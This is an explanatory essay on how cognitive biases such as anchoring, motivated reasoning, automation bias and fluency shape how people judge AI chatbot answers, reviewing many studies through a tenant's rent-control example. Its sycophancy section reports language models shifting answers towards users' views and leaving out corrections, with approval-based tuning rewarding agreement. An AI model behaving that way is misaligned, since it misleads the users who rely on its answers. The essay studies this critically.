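# How anchoring and motivated reasoning shape users' judgements of AI-generated answers

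## How a person comes to accept or reject an AI answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer almost any question in fluent prose, and users have to decide how much of each answer to believe. Decades before these chatbots existed, psychologists found that people's estimates lean towards a number they have already seen (anchoring) and that people judge evidence less critically when it supports a conclusion they want (motivated reasoning). A chatbot can also shift its answer towards the user's opinions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. If a user is more confident after a chat, the cause may be the user's own bias, the chatbot's bias, or a good answer.

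A person who asks a model a question starts with a prior belief, which is the probability she gives a claim before she sees the answer. The model produces an answer, and she judges it. She then rates the answer, perhaps with a thumbs-up, or asks something else.

Suppose a tenant is 70 per cent sure that rent control lowers rents across a whole city, not only in the flats it covers. She also hopes this is true, because her city votes on rent control next month and her lease runs out in the spring. She tells a chatbot her view and asks whether research supports it. The answer's stance is the side of the question it supports. The answer is congruent if it supports her view and incongruent if it opposes it.

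### Anchoring

Suppose a user reads in a chatbot's answer that average rents in some city fell by 4 per cent. A friend later asks her how far rents would fall in their own city, and she says 5. If the chatbot had written 15, she might have said 12. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a figure from a competent source is information. The rest is anchoring, the effect of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgement beyond what its information justifies.

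The classic text on anchoring is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty*, published in *Science* on 27 September 1974. They observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and that they typically adjust too little. In their demonstration (p. 1128), the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

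The wheel's number has no bearing on the United Nations, so a sensible person would ignore it, and the whole 20-point gap counts as bias. A chatbot's figure, however, usually has some bearing on the question. Researchers often report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. That share alone cannot show how much of the movement was justified.

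People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated too little from the result. Similarly, the tenant's first guess about rents could keep her from accepting a better figure in the answer, so anchoring may make her too slow to accept an answer as well as too quick.

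### Motivated reasoning

None of this requires the tenant to want a particular answer, and Tversky and Kahneman said explicitly that wishful thinking does not explain the biases they described. But the tenant does want one, so motivated reasoning can also affect their judgement. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that serves a conclusion one wants to reach.

The usual source for the idea of motivated reasoning is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990, *Psychological Bulletin*, 108, 480–498), which separates two goals that a person can bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion and uses the ways of thinking she considers most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal wants one particular conclusion and uses the ways of thinking most likely to produce it. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, but most later writers keep the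 term for the directional kind, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025). Hutmacher et al. add that one person can have both goals at once.

If the tenant had to defend a rent forecast before the city council, she would care most about accuracy, so she would ask which cities the research covered and what happened to the flats outside the controls. As a hopeful voter, she wants a particular conclusion, but she still needs reasons to believe it. According to Kunda, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided. The tenant remembers a friend whose controlled rent held steady for years. When a chatbot's answer contradicts her view, she remembers that chatbots make mistakes, but she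 did not think of this last week when a chatbot agreed with her.

Kunda argued that people come to believe what they want only as far as they can find reasons for it. The tenant should therefore accept an unwelcome answer if the argument for it is strong enough, though perhaps grudgingly. The theory predicts that she will tend to favour the answers she wants, so evidence that she sometimes accepts unwelcome ones would not refute it. A harder problem is that she already believes what she hopes is true, so her belief and her hope predict much the same verdict. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this problem as "observational equivalence".

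Wanting to be accurate does not reliably prevent either bias. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, but Kunda cited experiments by Kruglanski and Freund in which people anchored less when judging probabilities if they expected others to evaluate them or expected to justify themselves. She argued that the wish for accuracy helps only if people have a better strategy, recognise it as better and can bring it to mind. It can also make judgements worse. In one study she described, irrelevant details swayed people more if they expected to justify their predictions.

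### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing or trusting evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Suppose the tenant has moved abroad and no longer cares how the vote goes, but still thinks it 70 per cent likely that rent control lowers rents across a city. She asks the chatbot for examples of cities where rents fell after controls came in, gets four, and feels confirmed in her view. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguished motivated from unmotivated forms and held that people are usually selective without realising it.

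The best-known example of the unmotivated form is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the triplet 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind it by proposing further triplets, which the experimenter marked as fitting the rule or not. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers, although they had no stake in that particular rule. If the true rule was only that the numbers increase, every such triplet fit it, so these tests could not show that the guess was wrong.

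The tenant's four cities have the same weakness. Nickerson explained that the strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Rents sometimes fall in cities without controls too. If falls are about as common there, the ratio is close to 1 and her examples provide almost no evidence. She would have done better to ask how rents changed in comparable cities with and without controls.

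Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little attention to contrary information. Unlike confirmation bias, it favours the output whether or not it fits the user's belief. The idea comes largely from research on pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from a 1998 definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose the city's own housing report, open in another tab, contradicts a figure in the chatbot's answer. If the tenant repeats the chatbot's figure anyway, she makes an error of commission. If the answer leaves out the proposed law's exemption for new buildings, and she overlooks it although the ballot leaflet on her table spells it out, she makes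 an error of omission.

The term applies only if contrary information is available to her. Without the report or the leaflet, she would simply have trusted a source that was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she looks at it and accepts the machine's answer anyway.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights, some with an automated aid that prompted them about events on the display and some without. The aided group knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. They did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, but they often failed to act on what the display showed when the aid failed. On six events where the aid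 gave no prompt, they missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for the unaided group. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and they followed it 3.92 times on average.

When an answer contradicts what the tenant already believes, confirmation bias would lead her to reject it and automation bias would lead her to accept it. Both biases favour acceptance when the answer agrees with her, so her verdict alone cannot show which one influenced her. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* draws a similar contrast for doctors, who may overvalue evidence for the diagnosis they already presume, or may accept a system's guidance and stop looking further. Some people instead trust machines too little. They discount a machine's advice after seeing it err, even where it outperforms human judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

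Processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads and understands a text, also influences her judgement of an AI answer, whatever her beliefs or her opinion of machines. People can mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

### Sycophancy

The processes described so far happen in the user, whereas sycophancy is a property of the model's output. The output is sycophantic when it shifts towards the user's view or self-image more than the evidence warrants. This would be true even if the tenant never read the answer.

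According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Perez and colleagues noted in 2022 that language models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answers, and Sharma and colleagues later supplied the popular definition of sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. The idea that sycophancy also involves the user's self-image comes mostly from Cheng and colleagues. *PARROT* (2025) summarises their work as treating sycophancy as the protection of a user's "face", for instance by validating her or accepting her framing of a problem. An example would be praising the tenant's ordinary question as unusually thoughtful.

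An answer can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if the model leaves out a correction it should have made or proceeds as if a doubtful premise were true. It exempts warmth, politeness and genuine agreement when they don't compromise the model's independent judgement. Some changes to an answer are also justified. If the tenant mentions that the proposed law would cover new buildings too, the model should change its answer.

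*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as a model moving towards the user's belief by more than that belief is worth as evidence. Like anchoring, this combines a legitimate shift with an excess, and nobody can measure the excess without some idea of how large the legitimate shift should be. The paper also reports that legitimate and excessive shifts draw on partly overlapping components inside the model, so training or editing a model to be less sycophantic risks making it less responsive to useful information. The line between sycophancy and personalisation is also unclear, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out. An answer that focuses on tenants' worries because a tenant asked could be either.

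The definition of sycophancy does not require intention. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a stated opinion enters the model's computation early and biases the answer it then retrieves. The opinion is transmitted by a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When the researchers disabled those heads, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact.

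A user's reaction to an answer can influence later answers. When developers tune models for approval, agreeing with the user often scores better than disagreeing, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). So if the tenant gives answers a thumbs-up because they agree with her, and a company trains on ratings like hers, her motivated reasoning may make a later model slightly more sycophantic. A follow-up question has a faster effect, because the conversation already includes her opinion when the model writes its next answer.

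### One outcome, several causes

Suppose the tenant's confidence that rent control lowers city-wide rents rises from 70 to 85 per cent during the chat. Her odds have risen from 7:3 to 17:3, a factor of about 2.4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, justifies this increase if what she learned was about 2.4 times as probable in a world where rent control lowers those rents as in one where it does not.

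Perhaps the model found sound research and reported it fairly, and she gave it the weight it deserved. But she would also arrive at 85 if the answer was balanced and she skimmed the half she disliked, in which case the bias was hers. Or the model may have left out a serious caveat because she had announced her opinion, and she may then have read every line carefully and reasonably believed it.

The wording of a question can also lead a model to give an answer that supports the user's view. A user who asks why rent control lowers rents will probably get a list of reasons, and a landlord who typed the same words might get the same list. The model can produce this list without adjusting to anyone's opinion, though its failure to challenge the premise could still count as sycophancy under the broader definition. The user's choice of words may itself reflect confirmation bias.

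These causes can also combine, as when an answer is slightly slanted and the reader judges it slightly too leniently. The 85 per cent figure is the same in every case, so separating the causes takes an experiment that controls what the model knows of the reader's view independently of what she reads.

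## Anchoring on an answer that has been seen

In the earlier example, the tenant read the figure 4 in a chatbot's answer and forecast a 5 per cent fall in rents. If the figure had been 15, the tenant would have forecast a 12 per cent fall. Psychologists have two main explanations for this.

### How a number changes the next estimate

The older explanation, from Tversky and Kahneman, is insufficient adjustment. The tenant starts at 4, suspects that this is too low for her city, and moves up to the first value she finds plausible. If everything from 5 to 12 seems plausible, she stops at 5. If she starts from 15, she moves down and stops at 12. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to settle for the first acceptable value. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of anchoring on AI advice, cites Epley and Gilovich, who attribute small adjustments to time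 pressure and mental load, and a model by Lieder and colleagues in which stopping early is a sensible trade of accuracy for time.

The other explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To decide whether 4 per cent could be right, the tenant thinks of facts that would fit it, such as landlords who found ways round earlier controls. Those facts are still on her mind when she makes her own forecast, so the forecast comes out low. If she had seen the figure 15, she would have thought of different facts. On this account she doesn't move along a scale. The older explanation requires people to adjust from anchors in one direction, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do.

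The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time should help someone who stops adjusting too soon, while someone who has recalled mostly facts that fit the anchor would do better to look for facts that fit a different number. A chatbot may make selective recall easier than a wheel of fortune does, because it usually gives reasons for its figure that the user would otherwise have to think of herself.

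### The anchoring index and the weight of advice

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

The weight of advice needs only one person, but it needs three numbers from her exchange with the adviser. Suppose the tenant guesses that the proposed law would cover 40 per cent of the city's flats. The chatbot says 80, and she settles on 60. Her weight of advice is

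(final − first) / (advice − first) = (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

She has gone half of the way. Psychologists call this procedure, in which a person estimates, receives advice and estimates again, the judge-advisor system.

The two measures are closely related. If everyone in an experiment gives the anchor the same weight, and chance alone decides who sees which anchor, the average estimates of the two groups will differ by that weight times the difference between the anchors. The index then equals the weight. The people who watched the wheel in effect gave its number a weight of 0.36.

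The weight of advice can be extreme or undefined when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the tenant had guessed 78 and ended on 84, her weight would be 3, and if she had guessed 80, the same as the advice, it would be undefined. Researchers often drop such cases or cut the values off at 0 and 1, which affects the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after advice from a personal AI or a human expert. A regression over all rounds produced a weight of 0.55 for both advisers. After the researchers excluded gaps below five units and truncated the rest, the average weight of advice was 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. Rounds in which the first forecast and the advice were far apart have more influence on the regression. A difference of 0.1 between two studies may therefore come only from how they calculated the weight.

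### How much weight an answer deserves

How far the tenant should have moved depends on how accurate she and the chatbot are.

Suppose her guesses on questions like this have errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the chatbot's have 10. Suppose also that neither leans high or low, and that the errors are independent. If she gives the chatbot a weight w, the variance of her final error is

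(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10².

This is smallest when each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precisions are 1/400 and 1/100, so the best weight on the chatbot is 0.8, and the tenant should have ended on 72.

She gave the chatbot's figure too little weight by stopping at 60. A weight of 0.5 leaves her with a standard error of about 11.2 points, against 8.9 at the best weight. She would have done better to copy the chatbot's figure and ignore her own, which would have given a standard error of 10. If she were more accurate than the chatbot by the same margin, the best weight for its figure would be 0.2, and she should have stopped at 48.

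The best weight on the chatbot also depends on whether its errors are independent of the tenant's. If her guess came from newspaper articles that were also in the model's training data, the two estimates will tend to have similar errors. With the same standard deviations as before and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight on the chatbot is 1, because her own guess adds nothing useful. Yaniv (2012) divides an estimate into the truth, random error and a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error, but if both sources overestimate by 10 points, their average will also be 10 points too high.

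Long before chatbots, researchers found that people usually give other people's advice less weight than it deserves. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* calls this egocentric discounting and describes it as robust. A common figure for the average weight people give advice, from work by Soll and Larrick, is about 0.3. If the advice and the person's own judgement were equally accurate and independent, each would deserve 0.5. So a person can shift substantially towards an AI answer and still give it too little weight.

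### Is following AI advice anchoring at all?

Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by people's agreement with an AI. Their experiments predate ChatGPT, and their AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicted whether a school student would pass or fail a class. In the first experiment, 47 online workers practised on 15 students. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. The workers then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers had replaced correct predictions with wrong ones for eight of these students, so the AI was right in only 58.3 per cent of the cases.

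Rastogi and colleagues also varied the time workers had for each case between 10 and 25 seconds. On the eight altered cases, workers disagreed with the AI 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The researchers concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from an anchor.

In a second experiment, with 479 people, one group worked without the AI. This group was right 61.8 per cent of the time on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. The groups that saw the AI's prediction were right between 36 and 44 per cent of the time on the same cases, and did best when the researchers also told them that the AI's confidence was low. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to anchoring.

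The blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) disputes this reading. Jason Collins points out that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, since the experimenters had told them it was 85 per cent accurate and the practice cases bore this out. They would have had to ignore it completely to lose no accuracy on the cases where it was wrong. Ignoring it would also have made them less accurate on the cases where it was right, in which the groups with the AI did much better than the group without it. Over all cases, the assisted groups were right 61 to 62 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Collins argues that the AI's prediction is better understood as a prior, a starting belief that further evidence can change, and that using it is not a bias merely because it is sometimes wrong.

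Rastogi and colleagues' formula for anchoring helps show how serious this objection is. In their model, a person multiplies the odds from her prior belief, the student's data and the AI's prediction, and each factor can carry an exponent. An exponent of 1 on the AI's prediction gives it the right weight, and anything above 1 counts as anchoring. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, its "pass" should multiply the odds of a pass by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If it is right 58.3 per cent of the time, the factor is only 1.4. A worker who believed the experimenters and reasoned perfectly would use 5.7. Someone who knew that the true accuracy was 58.3 per cent would think she had an exponent of about 5.2, because 1.4 to the power 5.2 is about 5.7. The agreement rate can't distinguish this worker from one who is badly anchored.

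The effect of extra time is ambiguous for the same reason. With 25 seconds, a worker can read more of the student's record and find more evidence against a wrong prediction. She may be adjusting away from an anchor, or she may follow the AI until she finds a reason not to. Collins notes that these are distinct processes and that disagreement with the AI is the only sign of either. He also considers the statistical evidence for the time effect weak because the researchers had not preregistered their analysis and the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

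Collins goes further and argues that people usually adjust too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In data from Dietvorst and colleagues, one group of people who could alter an algorithm's forecasts made them less accurate. This is good evidence about statistical forecasting, where algorithms tend to beat people, but weaker evidence about the tenant, whose chatbot may be excellent on the number of flats in her city and poor on a law the council drafted last month.

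### Pathologists and tumour cells

Newer work with experts has the same difficulty. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the judgements in each round had a 10-second countdown.

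The researchers used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The average was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In a regression, which keeps the direction of each change, the weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

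Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but they also cite a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues for the view that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. By that standard, the experts gave the AI about the right weight. With the AI's help, their average error also fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

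Even the experts' heavier reliance on the AI under time pressure could be sensible, because their own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. Suppose the AI's typical error was the same as that of an unhurried expert working alone. The best weight on the AI would then be 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it, a rise of the same size as the one the researchers found. This is only a rough check, since the numbers depend on the AI's true accuracy.

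The two-week gap can also make the AI seem more influential than it was. Suppose an expert first estimates 40 and the true figure is about 62. When she looks again two weeks later, she would say 60 whatever the AI predicted. If the AI predicts 65, the ordinary formula gives her a weight of advice of 0.8, although the AI had no influence on her. The regression has the same weakness, since experts' second estimates and a reasonably accurate AI's predictions will both tend towards the truth. The study had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, which would have shown how much estimates move anyway.

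The study also counted how often experts switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one when the AI was wrong. They were judging whether the proportion of tumour cells was above or below 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. These switches occurred in 38 of 560 assisted judgements, about 7 per cent. In another 29, the AI was right and the expert switched from a wrong judgement to a correct one. The switches to a wrong judgement matter to patients whether or not the experts were biased, though some might have happened without the AI.

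### Anchors that carry no information

An experiment can show a bias more directly if the best weight is known to be zero, as it was for the wheel's number. The experimenter can use another irrelevant number or give advice that participants know is uninformative.

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments that used the second method. Participants moved their estimates even towards advice that the researchers had introduced as useless. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants used the advice on purpose. So people can give good advice too little weight, as the older research found, and still be unable to ignore bad advice.

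Collins's question about trust applies here too, because a participant who doubts that the advice is really useless has some reason to move their estimate a little towards it. Collins makes a similar point about a popular demonstration in which people are asked "Was Elvis older or younger than age 75 when he died?" and then guess his age at death. They may assume that the questioner chose 75 for a reason. They would have less reason to assume this if the number came from a wheel.

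In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the British government, tested whether access to a language model changes anchoring. It asked 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of questions online. One question was whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below a number that participants were told was random. The number was 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest. Participants then gave their own estimates. The correct answer is about 9,900.

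Among people without access to an AI model, the high anchor raised the median estimate by about 23,600, an anchoring index of 0.47. The increase was about 9,600 in a second group, who could consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash if they wished. A third group had to send the model at least one message before answering, and BIT put the increase in this group at about 2,000, an index of 0.04.

The model seems to have reduced anchoring mainly by telling people the answer. Among people who saw the low anchor, the median estimate was 589 without the model. BIT's regression implies a median of about 8,800, close to the correct answer, for those who had to consult it. A fourth group also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed their version of the model to ask questions instead of giving answers. The gap in that group was about 19,600, which is not reliably different from the gap without a model.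 This version was allowed to name and explain common traps in decision-making, so a warning about anchoring is unlikely to explain the third group's result.

People in the third group had apparently replaced a random number with a good one. But the question was easy for the model, and the trial didn't test what happens when the model is confidently wrong. Using a model also doesn't reduce such biases in every case. In another scenario, about magazine subscriptions, it made people more likely to be swayed by a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive.

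Uneven dropout also weakens the comparison between groups. In the group with no model, 94 per cent of participants finished, against 70 per cent of those who had to consult the ordinary model and 65 per cent of those with the questioning version. Some may have left because they had to wait for the model's replies. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse. The fall in the gap from 23,600 to 2,000 is still striking, but its exact size is uncertain.

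### Whether to guess before seeing the answer

To calculate a weight of advice, a researcher has to ask for a first estimate, and giving one can change how a person responds to the advice. Once the tenant has said 40, she may anchor on her own number, and some of her apparent distrust of the chatbot will then be attachment to her guess.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it. Contrary to what one might expect, they were less likely to end close to the advice than people who had made their own estimate first. The researchers call this the "push-away" effect. Someone who sees an estimate of 80 before forming her own may feel that she ought to change it, even when it is a good one.

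People who estimated first were also more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, according to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research. Getting advice either before or after estimating was better than getting none.

Results with AI advice mostly favour guessing first, although the gains vary. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in clinical imaging and found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they made their own assessment first. It also cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which requiring people to predict first improved overall accuracy only marginally. The net gain may be small because people who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice.

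*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its 130 participants were given two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without help got 33.0 per cent of the answers right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8 per cent. A third group, who could answer alone first and then again with ChatGPT available, reached 66.7 per cent.

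ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so anyone who consulted it more was likely to score higher. Participants in the third group sent 1.33 prompts on average. Those who had ChatGPT from the start sent only 0.63, so many of them never asked it anything. Trying the puzzle first seems to have made people more willing to seek help. Giving a first answer was also optional, and the experiment didn't test whether doing so would have protected anyone from a wrong answer by ChatGPT.

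Order can also reveal a bias, because people who read the same two texts in opposite orders have the same information and should on average reach the same judgement. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with 278 people who rated four products from Amazon. Participants first saw a product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers varied whether each source was positive or negative, and participants gave their opinion after each stage.

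The AI summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so they could still change an opinion formed from a summary. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. The effect of order is better evidence of anchoring than a high weight of advice, because interpreting it doesn't require knowing how accurate the sources are. But it doesn't identify the mechanism, since people may have read the second text less carefully. Search engines that show an AI summary above the links put it where it had the most influence in this experiment.

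Guessing first also carries a risk. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who have thought a question through are more likely to mention their conclusion when they ask for advice, which anchors the adviser. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), they found that people who include their own number gain less from averaging it with the adviser's, because the adviser then shares some of their errors. Both papers concern advice in general, but language models can also anchor on a user's number.

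Suppose the tenant tells the chatbot she thinks the law covers 40 per cent of flats, and it answers 60 when it would otherwise have said 80. She moves halfway, to 50, so her weight of advice is still 0.5. But she has moved only a quarter of the way to 80, the answer she would have received without sharing her guess. She would do better to write her guess on paper and not include it in her question.

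## How fluency and confidence lower doubt and checking

If the tenant keeps her guess to herself, the chatbot can't tailor its answer to it, but the way the answer is written can still influence her. An answer about rent control will probably be clear, well organised and confident whether or not it is right, and these qualities can make her believe it more and check it less.

### From easy reading to an unchecked answer

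Readers don't always notice why a text is easy to take in. True and familiar statements tend to be easy to take in, so readers may treat ease as a sign of truth even when it comes from short sentences or a clear typeface. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were slightly more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the colour of the text made it easy to read.

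Length, detail and tone probably work differently. A long explanation gives the tenant more reasons to believe the answer. A precise figure or a cited report suggests that somebody looked something up. A confident tone implies that the speaker is reliable, and people who are often confident but wrong eventually lose credibility. A chatbot can easily produce long, detailed and confident answers.

A small rise in belief can be enough to stop her checking. Suppose it takes the tenant two minutes to check a figure, and repeating a wrong one at a tenants' meeting would cost her 15 minutes of corrections. If p is her probability that the figure is right, checking is worthwhile when

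(1 − p) × 15 > 2,

which means whenever p is below about 0.87. A bare figure might leave her at 0.8, so she looks it up. If the same figure in a polished paragraph takes her to 0.9, she doesn't. She then never finds out that it was wrong, and has no reason to trust polished paragraphs less next time.

Style can also be a fair sign of quality. As with the tenant's four cities, its value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a chatbot is right on 70 per cent of questions like hers, and writes "certainly" in 80 per cent of its correct answers but only 40 per cent of its wrong ones. The ratio is 2, so the word should raise her confidence in an answer from 70 to 82 per cent. If the chatbot writes "certainly" in 80 per cent of both its correct and its wrong answers, her confidence should stay at 70 per cent. The same test applies to length and detail, and to citations, which she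 can also look up.

### Longer explanations and firmer wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well readers can tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people answers to exam or trivia questions and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

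They measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. So the models' confidence contained useful information about their reliability that was mostly missing from their explanations.

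In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence. Depending on the model, a typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words and a typical short one had 24 to 34. A third version gave the answer with a statement of confidence but no reasons. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. They also trusted short explanations more than answers without reasons. But the extra text did not help people spot errors, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

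This result may not hold for experts. Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled the model on these questions, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. A housing economist might find the mistake in a long explanation because there is more to examine.

Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was much higher after "I am sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and lowest after "I am not sure". The wording was uninformative, because the researchers had spread the three phrases evenly over the questions. But participants couldn't have known that, and it was reasonable to take "I am not sure" at face value, so this is weaker evidence of bias.

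Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. This was a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording was always reliable. People who used such a model for weeks might learn to rely more on its wording.

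*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's beliefs changed after they read AI responses, which is slightly different from how they rate an answer. In the study, 304 American adults each judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be left at 50. They then read an AI response and set the slider again. The responses had low or high detail and one of three levels of confidence. Low-confidence responses hedged, medium-confidence responses used plain statements, and high-confidence responses used expressions such as "undoubtedly".

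The researchers measured belief shift as the number of points a person moved towards the AI's side. They recorded a belief switch if the person crossed the midpoint. If the tenant starts at 70, reads a response that opposes her view and ends at 55, she has shifted by 15 points without switching. If she ends at 45, she has shifted by 25 points and switched.

Opinions shifted by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after very confident ones. Plain responses also reversed more opinions than hedged ones, but very confident responses did not reliably do so. High detail increased both shifts and reversals. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may put readers off. However, their tests compare each tone with hedging, so they give less direct evidence that very confident responses reverse fewer opinions than plain ones.

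Much of this shift in beliefs was justified, because the AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct, and participants' accuracy on them rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent. The detailed responses also contained more evidence, with at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Comparing tones is a cleaner test of style, because the researchers reworded the responses without changing their content. They also noticed that the model rarely hedged unless they asked it to, so the plain tone that moved beliefs most was its default.

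Hedging also had a drawback. People in the study moved away from the AI's side in about 23 per cent of trials after a hedged response, compared with about 18 per cent after a plain or very confident one. Misreading explains some of these moves. In nearly 10 per cent of all trials, participants misidentified which side the AI was on, and in most of those trials they moved away from its actual side.

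Explicit warnings may also lower people's confidence whether the model is right or wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), two of three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 and 3.96. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the displays did not significantly widen that difference. A general drop in confidence helps only if people were overconfident to begin with.

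### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong.

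In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult the model. But the model ran live and about a tenth of requests failed, so participants did not all receive the same help.

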